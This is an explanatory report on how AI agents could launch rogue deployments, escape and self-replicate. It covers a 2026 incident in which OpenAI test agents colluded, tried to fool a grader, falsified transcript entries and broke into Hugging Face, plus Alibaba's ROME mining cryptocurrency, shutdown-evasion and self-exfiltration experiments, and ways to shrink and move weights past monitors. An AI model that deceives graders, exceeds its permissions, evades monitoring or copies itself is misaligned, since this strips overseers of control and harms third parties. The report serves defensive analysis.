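The attacker has access from the start. Agents need accounts, passwords and permission to run programs to write software or run experiments, so the host supplies them. An agent that misuses its own account may not leave the traces that a break-in often does, such as failed logins or connections from an unfamiliar address.

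The developer also supplies the computing power. It may start thousands of copies of a large model in an evening for its own purposes, and it pays to run them all. Outside the developer's systems, a single copy would need to rent or steal about twenty chips.

An agent that works on a company's code can usually read much of it, along with the documentation and configuration files. If the company also trained the model on those systems, the model may have learned their weak points before its first real task. Ordinary work also makes an attack harder to notice, because where hundreds of agents are testing software for security flaws, one more agent probing the network looks much like the rest.

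The most serious risk is that an agent could gain administrator rights and tamper with the host's logs, alarms and shutdown commands.

The host also has advantages. Because it owns the machines, it can stop them without a warrant or a foreign government's consent. It can keep records on equipment the AI can't reach, send someone to pull out cables, and stop every program in the building, including legitimate ones. It can also read any plans the AI works out in writing, because that text passes through the host's machines, whereas a bank under attack by a criminal gang can rarely read the gang's messages.

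Most of the attacker's advantages help it before anyone notices it, when the host can't yet use most of its own. So a lot depends on how long the AI can work unnoticed and whether it can reach the controls in that time.

### Agents at work in four AI companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment and keep it going against various levels of security. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue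 deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

METR found that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions, the skills a hidden deployment would need most. As for motive, agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

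A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, playing what 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes as an evil version of Anthropic's model Claude trying to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The models METR studied had to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so an AI in the same position would have produced such notes on its host's machines. METR therefore thought that fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of that time.

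This is good evidence for the host's side as long as models still need to write their reasoning down and someone is reading it. METR concluded overall that agents could not hide a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. That leaves open how long a deployment might run before the company had any reason to investigate.

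The companies took part voluntarily, and each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. They could also remove non-public details, and METR reported a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, including how hard to resist redactions. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

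### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tested the insider argument on a scale nobody had planned. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software and a known flaw in it, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Retrieving the flag proves that the attack worked. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet or to each other, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network.

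The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent that couldn't get a file it needed during a training run left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, all the agents had the same login for Artifactory, so they could use it as a message board without breaking into anything. Later in May they found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory.

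After the agents overloaded Artifactory in early July, OpenAI wiped the message board and restarted the tests with tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. For the investigation, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

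On 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could not reveal the flag. It found a new way to leave messages in Artifactory and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. In the attack that followed, around 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

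Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. It also found that agents were more likely to join in when they could use more computing power for reasoning. The host's ample computing power therefore supplied the resources for the attack and also gave agents time to exhaust the permitted methods and look for others.

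Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without attacking the software. They didn't submit these flags, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a grader to check their transcripts for cheating. Instead, hundreds of them worked together to fool the grader. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

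The agents were somewhat organized. One agent with an unusually large budget sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though doing so could ruin their own chances of passing.

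The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find information there about how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public view. Early the next morning agents extracted the first data from the company's servers, and that afternoon they ran their first commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling a single program to having administrator access across several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside the scope of their tasks and joined anyway, mainly to help with the cheating research.

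At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By then all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. The remaining agents carried on without coordinators. According to OpenAI's timeline, they joined Hugging Face's private network late that evening and downloaded its source code shortly after midnight. Hugging Face revoked their access on 13 July. Some agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and at least one assumed the fault was temporary and decided to wait.

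### False entries in the records

Records are among the host's main advantages, and the agents tampered with some of them. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined, where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automated grader, not people. But such entries can also mislead an investigator, and the team could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

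OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This may be compatible with the investigators' finding if the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts the investigators received. Neither account settles this, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they finished theirs.

The investigators also had to rely on AI to read most of the material, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and sometimes adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They saw no sign of deliberate deception but were not confident they would have spotted it. Defenders who investigate a large group of agents may often have to rely on AI in this way, because people can't read that much text in the time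 available.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face caught the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intrusion was flagged by the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security alerts. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When it tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking, so it used an open model on its own hardware instead. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it still did not know whose AI had carried it out.

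OpenAI didn't know either, although people there had seen parts of the story for weeks:

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents were posting messages and reaching the internet | Did not pass the warning on effectively |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning led to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
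| 5 July | Someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Rebuilt Artifactory and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had suffered an attack by AI agents | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on Artifactory accounts | Traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Credentials found in the investigation matched those stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym entirely |

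The discovery on 20 July was partly luck. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first took data from Hugging Face's servers, and ten weeks since the first note in Artifactory. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate.

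Monitoring was only part of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI also failed to act on signs it had seen. The clearest example is the alert of 27 June, which responders traced to the right test. They also found the message board, but let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain the decision, but agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack things, so scanning a network may not have seemed alarming. The insider argument predicts this kind of cover, and it worked without the agents trying to hide.

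The agents did the most damage to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Some of them ran on a third model, which had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. They found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator rights over Artifactory. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. By 15:59 they had broken out of their restricted environment and taken full control of one of the machines it ran on, from which they could run commands elsewhere in the research cluster. By 17:00 they had replaced parts of the test they were taking. OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

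OpenAI does not say that the agents used the monitoring tool's credentials, but within three hours of an alarm, they had reached the system that raised it. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would have had nearly three more hours to interfere with that system.

Once OpenAI's staff acted, they made quick progress. In the first hours of 20 July they ended six sets of programs that the agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Finding everything that ran on the research model and its relatives took longer, even though OpenAI had full control of its own machines. OpenAI reported all of it shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found the last known version still running. That version had little traffic, and there is no evidence that anyone or anything had hidden it.

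### Cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba

A team at Alibaba mistook its own agent for an ordinary security problem before OpenAI did. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper about training a model called ROME to carry out software tasks, describes what happened. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing large numbers of calculations.

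The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the violations kept returning with no clear pattern, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with the records of ROME's training. The suspicious traffic occurred when the model was using tools and running code. In one case it had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone control the machine remotely. It had also diverted AI chips from training to mining. Neither action was in its instructions or necessary for its tasks.

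The paper covers all this in a few paragraphs, gives no figures for the mining's duration or earnings, and does not explain how the team stopped it. The researchers describe the behavior as a side effect of training by trial and error, and they responded by creating examples of safe behavior for later training. There is little evidence that ROME was saving money to buy its own servers. The case does show that an agent can divert its host's chips to another use, and that the host may notice the network traffic before it suspects the agent.

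### What the cases show about noticing and stopping

In all three discoveries, the first useful alarm came from ordinary network and account security equipment. Nobody caught the agents by reading their reasoning, although it was often explicit about what they were doing. OpenAI missed this reasoning because the monitors that read it did not cover these tests. METR's test at Anthropic suggests that reading the reasoning is the host's best chance of catching an insider, so the July incident may understate what a better prepared host could do.

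Two of the three alarms also came from outside the team running the agents. Hugging Face was a separate company, and Alibaba Cloud ran its firewall as a managed service. An insider that took over its own team's monitoring would still have had to deal with these alarms, so a host has a reason to let outsiders run some of its alarms.

People still did poorly at noticing the agents, even though these did little to avoid attention. The agents overloaded a shared service until it failed, left tens of thousands of messages on it, and attacked a well-known company. An AI with the same abilities and a reason to hide would have been harder to find.

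The evidence on stopping the agents looks better for the defenders, but it is also weaker. Revoking credentials locked the agents out of Hugging Face, and ending their runs stopped them at OpenAI. That fits METR's judgment from the spring that agents could not withstand a determined shutdown. But these agents were trying to pass a test, so they had little reason to protect themselves from people, and the investigators did not report any plan by the agents to survive a shutdown.

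Ending a process, or even retiring a model, does not remove what it has stolen, stored or changed. When most of the agents in the incident stopped on 12 July, the rest continued with the access the group had already gained. A week later, agents running on another model picked up keys that earlier ones had left behind. The host has to clean up separately, and may have to rely on records that the agents could edit.

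### How close did it come to a takeover?

Soon after the report appeared, Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a personal assessment that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra was comparing it with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or opened an answer file. The incident involved more agents, and they cooperated better, pursued their aims for longer, and were willing to go further in deceiving.

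The takeover Cotra describes would begin with agents setting up a hidden deployment on an AI company's machines and compromising the systems meant to detect it. People keep supplying chips and training better models, which the existing agents recruit. The new models hide and extend the deployment, while the company hands over more of its work to them. Eventually the agents control the company in practice. If governments and armies have also come to depend on its models by then, the agents could seize power outside the company too. Cotra thought in late August that leading agents would probably be able to take the first step, a lasting hidden deployment, within six months, but gave no such estimate for the later steps.

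OpenAI takes a milder view, calling the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed several things to coincide: impossible tasks, agents that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The agents also lacked OpenAI's product safeguards. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell, in some tests by a factor of more than 100.

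That reduction helps customers, but the argument about insiders concerns the models a company uses internally, which lacked the safeguards. The coincidence also looks less rare on inspection. OpenAI says it is hard to ensure that every problem in a large training run has a proper solution. It also found that the research model's attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more common during training, partly because some earned rewards, so the model had in a sense practiced on its host's systems.

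Other developers' models have also exceeded their limits. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, told OpenAI about 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of a hacking test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved models from a different lab. The events took place in a controlled imitation of a real network, so they are better evidence of how widespread the behavior is than of how much harm it could do.

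A reader who replied to Cotra objected instead that "rogue" may be the wrong way to describe a system that is simply trying very hard to finish its task. Communicating, hiding information and influencing the grader all help with that. The transcripts support this description of the agents' motives. Whether it is reassuring depends on the task, since an agent that must keep running to finish its task could use the same methods against people who want to switch it off.

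Cotra's "more than half" is hard to assess because there is no scale for the distance, and the remaining steps may be the most difficult. The July agents were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense. OpenAI had started them deliberately and knew they were running, even if it did not know what they were doing, and most would have stopped when their budgets ran out. To go further, agents would have to keep themselves running after the company thought they had finished, and fool people as well as an imaginary grader. METR had found agents weak at this kind of stealth only a few months before.

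Still, in Cotra's account, dependence on human hardware can work in the attacker's favor. The agents would not need to buy chips, find electricity or build robots during the early steps, as long as the company believed it was supplying these things for its own benefit. The company could switch the agents off at any time but would see no reason to.

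## What changes once the AI has copied itself elsewhere?

A company can switch off its agents whenever it likes, as long as they all run on machines it owns or rents. If one agent has copied the model's weights to a server abroad, the company can end every process in its own data centers and cut the power, but the copy will keep running until the defenders find the server and get its owner to shut it down.

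Defenders also can't tell when they have found every copy, since finding three outside copies doesn't show that there were only three. Barnett explains that even an honest developer could not prove it had deleted a model. Even with tamper-proof logs of the whole training run, someone could have reconstructed the weights from physical signals that leak from the hardware, such as changes in its power use. The developer could do this far more easily than an outsider. Monitoring that begins after training also cannot rule out a copy that left earlier. Barnett therefore classes creating a catastrophically dangerous model, and not only releasing it, as almost impossible to reverse.

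Barnett writes mainly about governments that must convince rival governments. Defenders hunting a rogue AI have an easier task because they need to convince only themselves, but the AI may have edited the records they rely on. The danger of a missed copy depends on the model, and Barnett notes that some systems could spread widely while still being far from capable of large-scale harm.

### Five stages of an escape

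To escape, an AI has to obtain its weights, move them out, find hardware, start the model there, and pay for the machines or keep access to them some other way.

Obtaining the weights is difficult because a model does not normally have access to its own file. The weights are on the servers that run the model and in the developer's storage, and the agent's account may not have permission to read either. An agent that a customer runs over the internet has even less access. An AI built on an open model does not need this access, since anyone can download the weights.

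To move its weights, the AI must send a very large file through a network that the developer controls. It then needs a machine with enough AI chips, which it can rent, break into or get from a human helper. To start the model, it must install the right software, load the weights and check that the copy responds. Engineers do this routinely, but AI agents have often failed at it. Keeping control of the machines is the only stage with no end, because the bills keep coming and the owner may notice at any time.

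The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides the problem in much the same way. Its 2025 test suite, *RepliBench*, covers four abilities: obtaining weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining resources such as money, and persisting on those computers without coming back under human control. AISI reasons that a model that lacks any of these abilities probably can't replicate on its own, though one that passes every test separately might still fail to combine the steps.

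### How long the weights take to leave

Transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. The weights of a top open model are about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days, at 10 megabits per second.

A developer can use this difference by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. The limit barely slows legitimate work when the output is mostly text, since 10 megabits per second is enough for about 200,000 English words every second. A research cluster could still send out its code and results with little delay.

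A limit on a whole company's outgoing data would be less practical. If a billion users each received a thousand words a day, the text alone would come to about 6 terabytes daily, and a stolen model could leave within hours, hidden in that traffic. The developer would have to set limits for each group of machines and send its answers to customers through a gateway that allows only text and measures how much passes through.

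The extra days help only if someone notices the transfer. OpenAI aims to pause suspicious activity within about an hour, which would leave time to interrupt even the 2.2-hour transfer. But in the July incident, OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were responsible until nine days after they first stole data from Hugging Face. A 9.3-day transfer that started with that theft would have been almost complete by then.

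Limiting the total amount of data a cluster can send out is a stronger protection than limiting the speed. If the cluster may send only 100 gigabytes a month without human approval, sending a terabyte takes ten months. Reliable traffic records also help after an incident. If less data has left the network than the smallest usable version of the model contains, no complete copy left by that route. This doesn't rule out a copy on a portable drive or in a second data center that already held the weights, but it gives defenders stronger evidence that the model didn't escape than a failed search for copies would.

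All these calculations depend on the size of the file, which the AI may be able to shrink. A model usually stores each of its numbers, or parameters, in two bytes. Engineers routinely reduce this to one byte or half a byte, with some loss of quality, to run models on cheaper hardware. A thief could compress the file further by accepting a slow recovery afterward. Barnett cites a January 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues, *Aggressive compression enables LLM weight theft*. An AI could also send a smaller model.

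| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top open model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| The same model at a quarter of the size | 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| Model with 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 54 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 12 hours |
| Model with 9 billion parameters, half a byte each | 4.5 gigabytes | 36 seconds | 1 hour |

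In the extreme case, the AI sends no weights. It could start a public model on an outside machine and send it only instructions and notes, which might total a few megabytes, too little for any traffic limit to catch. But the outside model would be different and usually weaker, it might not pursue the same aims, and the developer's own model would still be inside. Traffic limits therefore protect best against the escape of the largest models, which defenders also have the most reason to contain.

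### Palisade Research's experiment

Until 2026, researchers had mostly tested the stages of an escape separately or given the AI access to the target machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research had AI agents break into a machine and set up a working model there in a single run.

Each run used two simulated computers on a private network. The agent worked on one, which also held the model weights to copy. The other ran a web application with a security flaw the researchers had planted. A single prompt told the agent to break in, find the login details, and install a complete copy of the model and the software that made it an agent. The agent received no help after that. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

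The open models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B instead, about 119 gigabytes. Their results therefore show how well they could install a model on a machine they had broken into, but not whether they could steal their own weights from Anthropic or OpenAI.

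Some models often refused the task. Air and colleagues left refusals out of their success rates, which makes sense for measuring ability. In the last column below, refusals count as failures.

| Agent's model | Weights copied | Successes, excluding refusals | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72.5% |
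| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |

The samples are small. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, so its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between 20 and 50 percent. But the change over time is too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6 reached 81 percent nine months later. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded. All these models were available in early May 2026, so the best current ones could probably do better.

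The older models could already hack the targets. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but moved the weights across in only eight and got a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and moved the weights in all 35. On these easy targets, most of the progress was in engineering: transferring a large file and getting a model to run.

The researchers then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines from three cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single prompt. The model broke into the American machine, installed itself and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. Making the three copies, across three continents, took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human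 help. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working and could have continued.

This chain was a demonstration, and the chance of repeating it is hard to judge. If each step succeeded a third of the time, a chain of three would work about once in 27 attempts. A copy spreading in the wild could try many targets, so it would not need every attempt to succeed. If each attempt worked a third of the time, a copy that tried four machines before the owner of its host machine removed it would leave more than one new copy on average, and the number of copies would grow.

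That calculation assumes four suitable machines, which the experiment made easy to find and break into. Each target had one simple flaw and none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a real company would have. Each also stored login details where the agent could reach them, which real web applications rarely do. The researchers gave the agent the target's address, and every target had the right AI chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in practice would probably be finding servers with these chips that are reachable over the internet and easy enough to break into, but they did not test this.

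The experiment also didn't test whether the copies could keep control of a machine for long, since nobody was trying to remove them. It is strong evidence that AI agents can move a model and start it elsewhere, but only weak evidence about the other steps of an escape.

### Other tests of self-replication

When AISI ran RepliBench on seven leading models in 2025, none could do everything that replication requires. Given ten tries at a task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 task groups, but in only nine groups on the hardest versions. The models were good at renting servers and sending cryptocurrency. They never fooled an identity check with a forged document and a matching selfie, and they struggled to get weights past realistic defenses or to set up copies that would last.

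These results are now mostly outdated. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* says AISI later reported that success on simplified replication tasks had risen from under 5 percent in 2023 to more than 60 percent by mid-2025, with some progress on identity checks. AISI still thought real-world replication was unlikely at that time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses that the abilities were improving only in controlled, simplified environments.

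In a test at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues studied how agents respond when something keeps shutting them down (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2026). They ran the agents on a cluster, a group of machines under common management software, and told each agent that its main job was to keep its service available. Meanwhile, an automatic process kept removing running copies of that service. Starting more copies under the same entry in the management software did not help, because the process removed those too. To succeed, the agent had to create a separate entry that the process was not targeting.

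Most of the 21 model variants recognized the problem and many started extra copies, but 14 never succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 70 percent. Several models started far more copies than they needed, which would have made them easy to notice. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The new copies stayed on the same cluster, so its operator could still have switched everything off. The test covers evading one automatic shutdown rule, not taking weights to another owner's machines.

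*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the evidence in October and judged autonomous replication "speculative". It found that RepliBench conflicted with a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which an open model copied itself to a machine it already had access to. Neither covered a realistic sequence of obstacles, such as finding resources and evading detection while continuing to spread. Palisade Research's chain fills part of this gap by joining the steps together, but its obstacles were still artificial.

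Two other teams have since gone further. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, that used a small open model to plan its attacks. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses, and in a week it copied itself to about three-fifths of them on average. Only machines with suitable chips ran the model, and copies on the others sent their prompts to those machines. Palisade Research's agents did not have to deal with a mixed network like this one, where most targets could not run a model. The researchers deliberately did not try to make the worm hard to detect.

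In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic tested replication on cheap household devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models, starting with the open model GLM-5.2, completed the whole process, although Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the tests left out some security steps. Based on past trends, Zhou and Freeman expected small models to complete the whole process by the end of 2026.

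If they are right, the AI would find hardware much more easily, because there are far more household devices than servers with AI chips. Zhou and Freeman estimate that copies on such devices might take days to double in number, and a model that small and slow could do much less than the one that escaped a large developer.

### Would an AI try to escape?

Nearly all these tests measure whether an AI can copy itself when told to. There is less evidence about whether it would do so on its own initiative.

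Some models have tried to copy themselves in artificial situations where researchers had given them a reason to do so. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus extra training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an opportunity to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. Other researchers have seen models try to copy their weights when told that they would be replaced. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own tests, even as models became much better at the tasks involved.

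Nobody designed the July incident to tempt the agents, and they had little to gain from escaping, because a copy of the model elsewhere would not have helped them pass their test.

A different task could change that, because an agent with a goal that takes months has a practical reason to avoid interruption. Developers are training models to work for longer on their own, and Air and colleagues think a drive for self-preservation might appear in this kind of training. Tests so far have neither confirmed this prediction nor ruled it out.

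People can also supply the motive. Palisade Research needed only one prompt, and a criminal could write a similar one. Refusals offer limited protection, since the Qwen models refused inconsistently and the researchers could often get around refusals by describing the task as a competition or a safety test. Anyone who holds the weights of an open model can also train the refusals away. Defenders therefore have to plan for what an open model can do, whatever its inclinations. Inclinations matter more when only the developer holds the weights, because either the model itself or an intruder would first have to steal them.

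### The self-exfiltration window

A copy that has just escaped is at its weakest because the AI still relies on a few machines that the defenders can identify. This is the self-exfiltration window that Gruetzemacher describes.

The window is one of four situations in his scheme, which sorts hostile AI systems by how capable and how firmly established they are. A weak system with few footholds is a nuisance. A population of fairly weak copies spread over rented servers and consumer devices is hard to remove because there are so many. The worst case is a system that is both highly capable and firmly established. An AI in the window is highly capable but not yet established, so the defenders aim to catch it before it gains footholds.

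Each additional copy makes it harder for the defenders to remove them all. If they have a 90 percent chance of finding any particular copy, and finding one doesn't help them find the others, their chance of removing everything is 90 percent with one copy, 35 percent with ten, and 12 percent with twenty. In practice, their odds would often be better because they could use one copy to find others, for example through a shared payment account or a record of connections between them. The AI could leave fewer such clues by setting up each copy differently. Palisade Research's agents used different transfer methods and configurations in different runs, even though they weren't trying to hide.

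Defenders probably have more time to stop a large model than a small one. Qwen3.6-27B needed one AI chip per copy and was on four machines in less than three hours, although the researchers had prepared those machines for it. A model that needs about twenty linked chips can run in fewer places, and each new copy requires a purchase or break-in that someone might notice. Borders slow the defenders more than the AI. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between machines in one region, while anyone trying to shut the copies down would face several legal systems.

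After the window closes, defenders may have to settle for containment, and even containment that appears successful may not last. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI could survive it by splitting its weights among many consumer devices and leaving a small program to monitor the news. When reports suggested that the defenders were relaxing their emergency measures, the program would reassemble the model and restart it. This plan is demanding, because the AI would first need login details for a great many devices and would run very slowly once restarted.

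The defenders could keep some measures in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. Gruetzemacher considers this the surest method but doubts that people would accept it unless the damage was close to existential. Anthropic's team draws a similar conclusion about small replicators on household devices. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes its advice to make systems harder to infect and to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay".

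### What the AI gives up by leaving

An AI running outside its developer's systems is much harder to switch off, but it has far fewer resources. It has to replace the developer's chips with whatever it can rent or steal.

Air and colleagues put the rental price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so the twenty chips needed for one copy of a large model would cost $50 to $80 an hour, or roughly $36,000 to $58,000 a month. A criminal group could afford that, and an AI that could earn or steal money might too. A thousand copies would need 20,000 chips and cost between $1.2 million and $1.9 million a day, and a customer ordering that many chips can expect questions. A small model can run on a single older chip for $1 to $2 an hour, but it can do less.

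The new hosts can also shut down the copies they run. A cloud company can close the account if a payment fails, the customer's identity turns out to be false, or another company complains of an attack. The owner of a hacked server can wipe it, and may do so for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a routine software update or slow performance. By escaping, the AI moves from one powerful host that knows it well to many weaker ones that don't know it is there. Each of them can remove one copy, but none can stop the AI alone.

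The AI therefore has to gain machines faster than it loses them. It could copy itself quickly enough to do so. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. At the pace of the three-copy chain, a copy that lasted ten days would have time to make more than 250 others, but it would run out of suitable machines long before that, especially if it needed servers with many AI chips.

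The escaped copy loses the other benefits of being an insider. It no longer has working accounts on the developer's systems or ordinary work to hide behind, and nobody is training a better version of it. The developer will keep releasing stronger models, some of which may help hunt for it. But it escapes the developer's monitors and anyone who was reading its reasoning.

An AI can copy itself elsewhere and still run on its developer's hardware, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. An undetected rogue deployment could keep using its developer's chips and hold a copy elsewhere in case of a shutdown. But making that copy would be risky, because a very large file leaving the network is one of the easiest signs for a prepared developer to spot, and it could start the investigation the AI had been trying to avoid.

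## Can an AI spread over many scattered machines stay powerful?

An escaped AI is hardest to switch off when it runs on many machines that belong to different people. But a large model needs about twenty chips with fast links between them, and most of the machines an AI could rent or break into have fewer chips and are far apart. The AI may therefore have to give up some power to stay hidden, and how much depends on how it spreads itself out.

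An AI spread over many machines could run many full copies of itself, each on its own chip or small cluster. It could split one model across distant machines, with each holding only part of the weights. It could store only its instructions and memories, instead of weights, and pay to use a commercial model. Or it could leave inactive copies in storage and start them later.

| Arrangement | What it needs | Speed | What could reveal it | What would stop it |
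|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | One chip per copy for a small model, about twenty for a large one | Normal | Chip orders, cloud bills, attacks on other systems | Shutting down every copy |
| One split model | Enough connected machines to hold all the weights | Often a few tokens a second | Steady traffic among the same machines | Removing every machine that holds a particular part |
| Agents using a commercial model | A cheap server and an account | Normal | The provider's records of prompts and payments | Closing its account with every provider it can use |
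| Inactive copies | Storage space | None until restarted | A search of the right drive | Deleting the files or denying them hardware |

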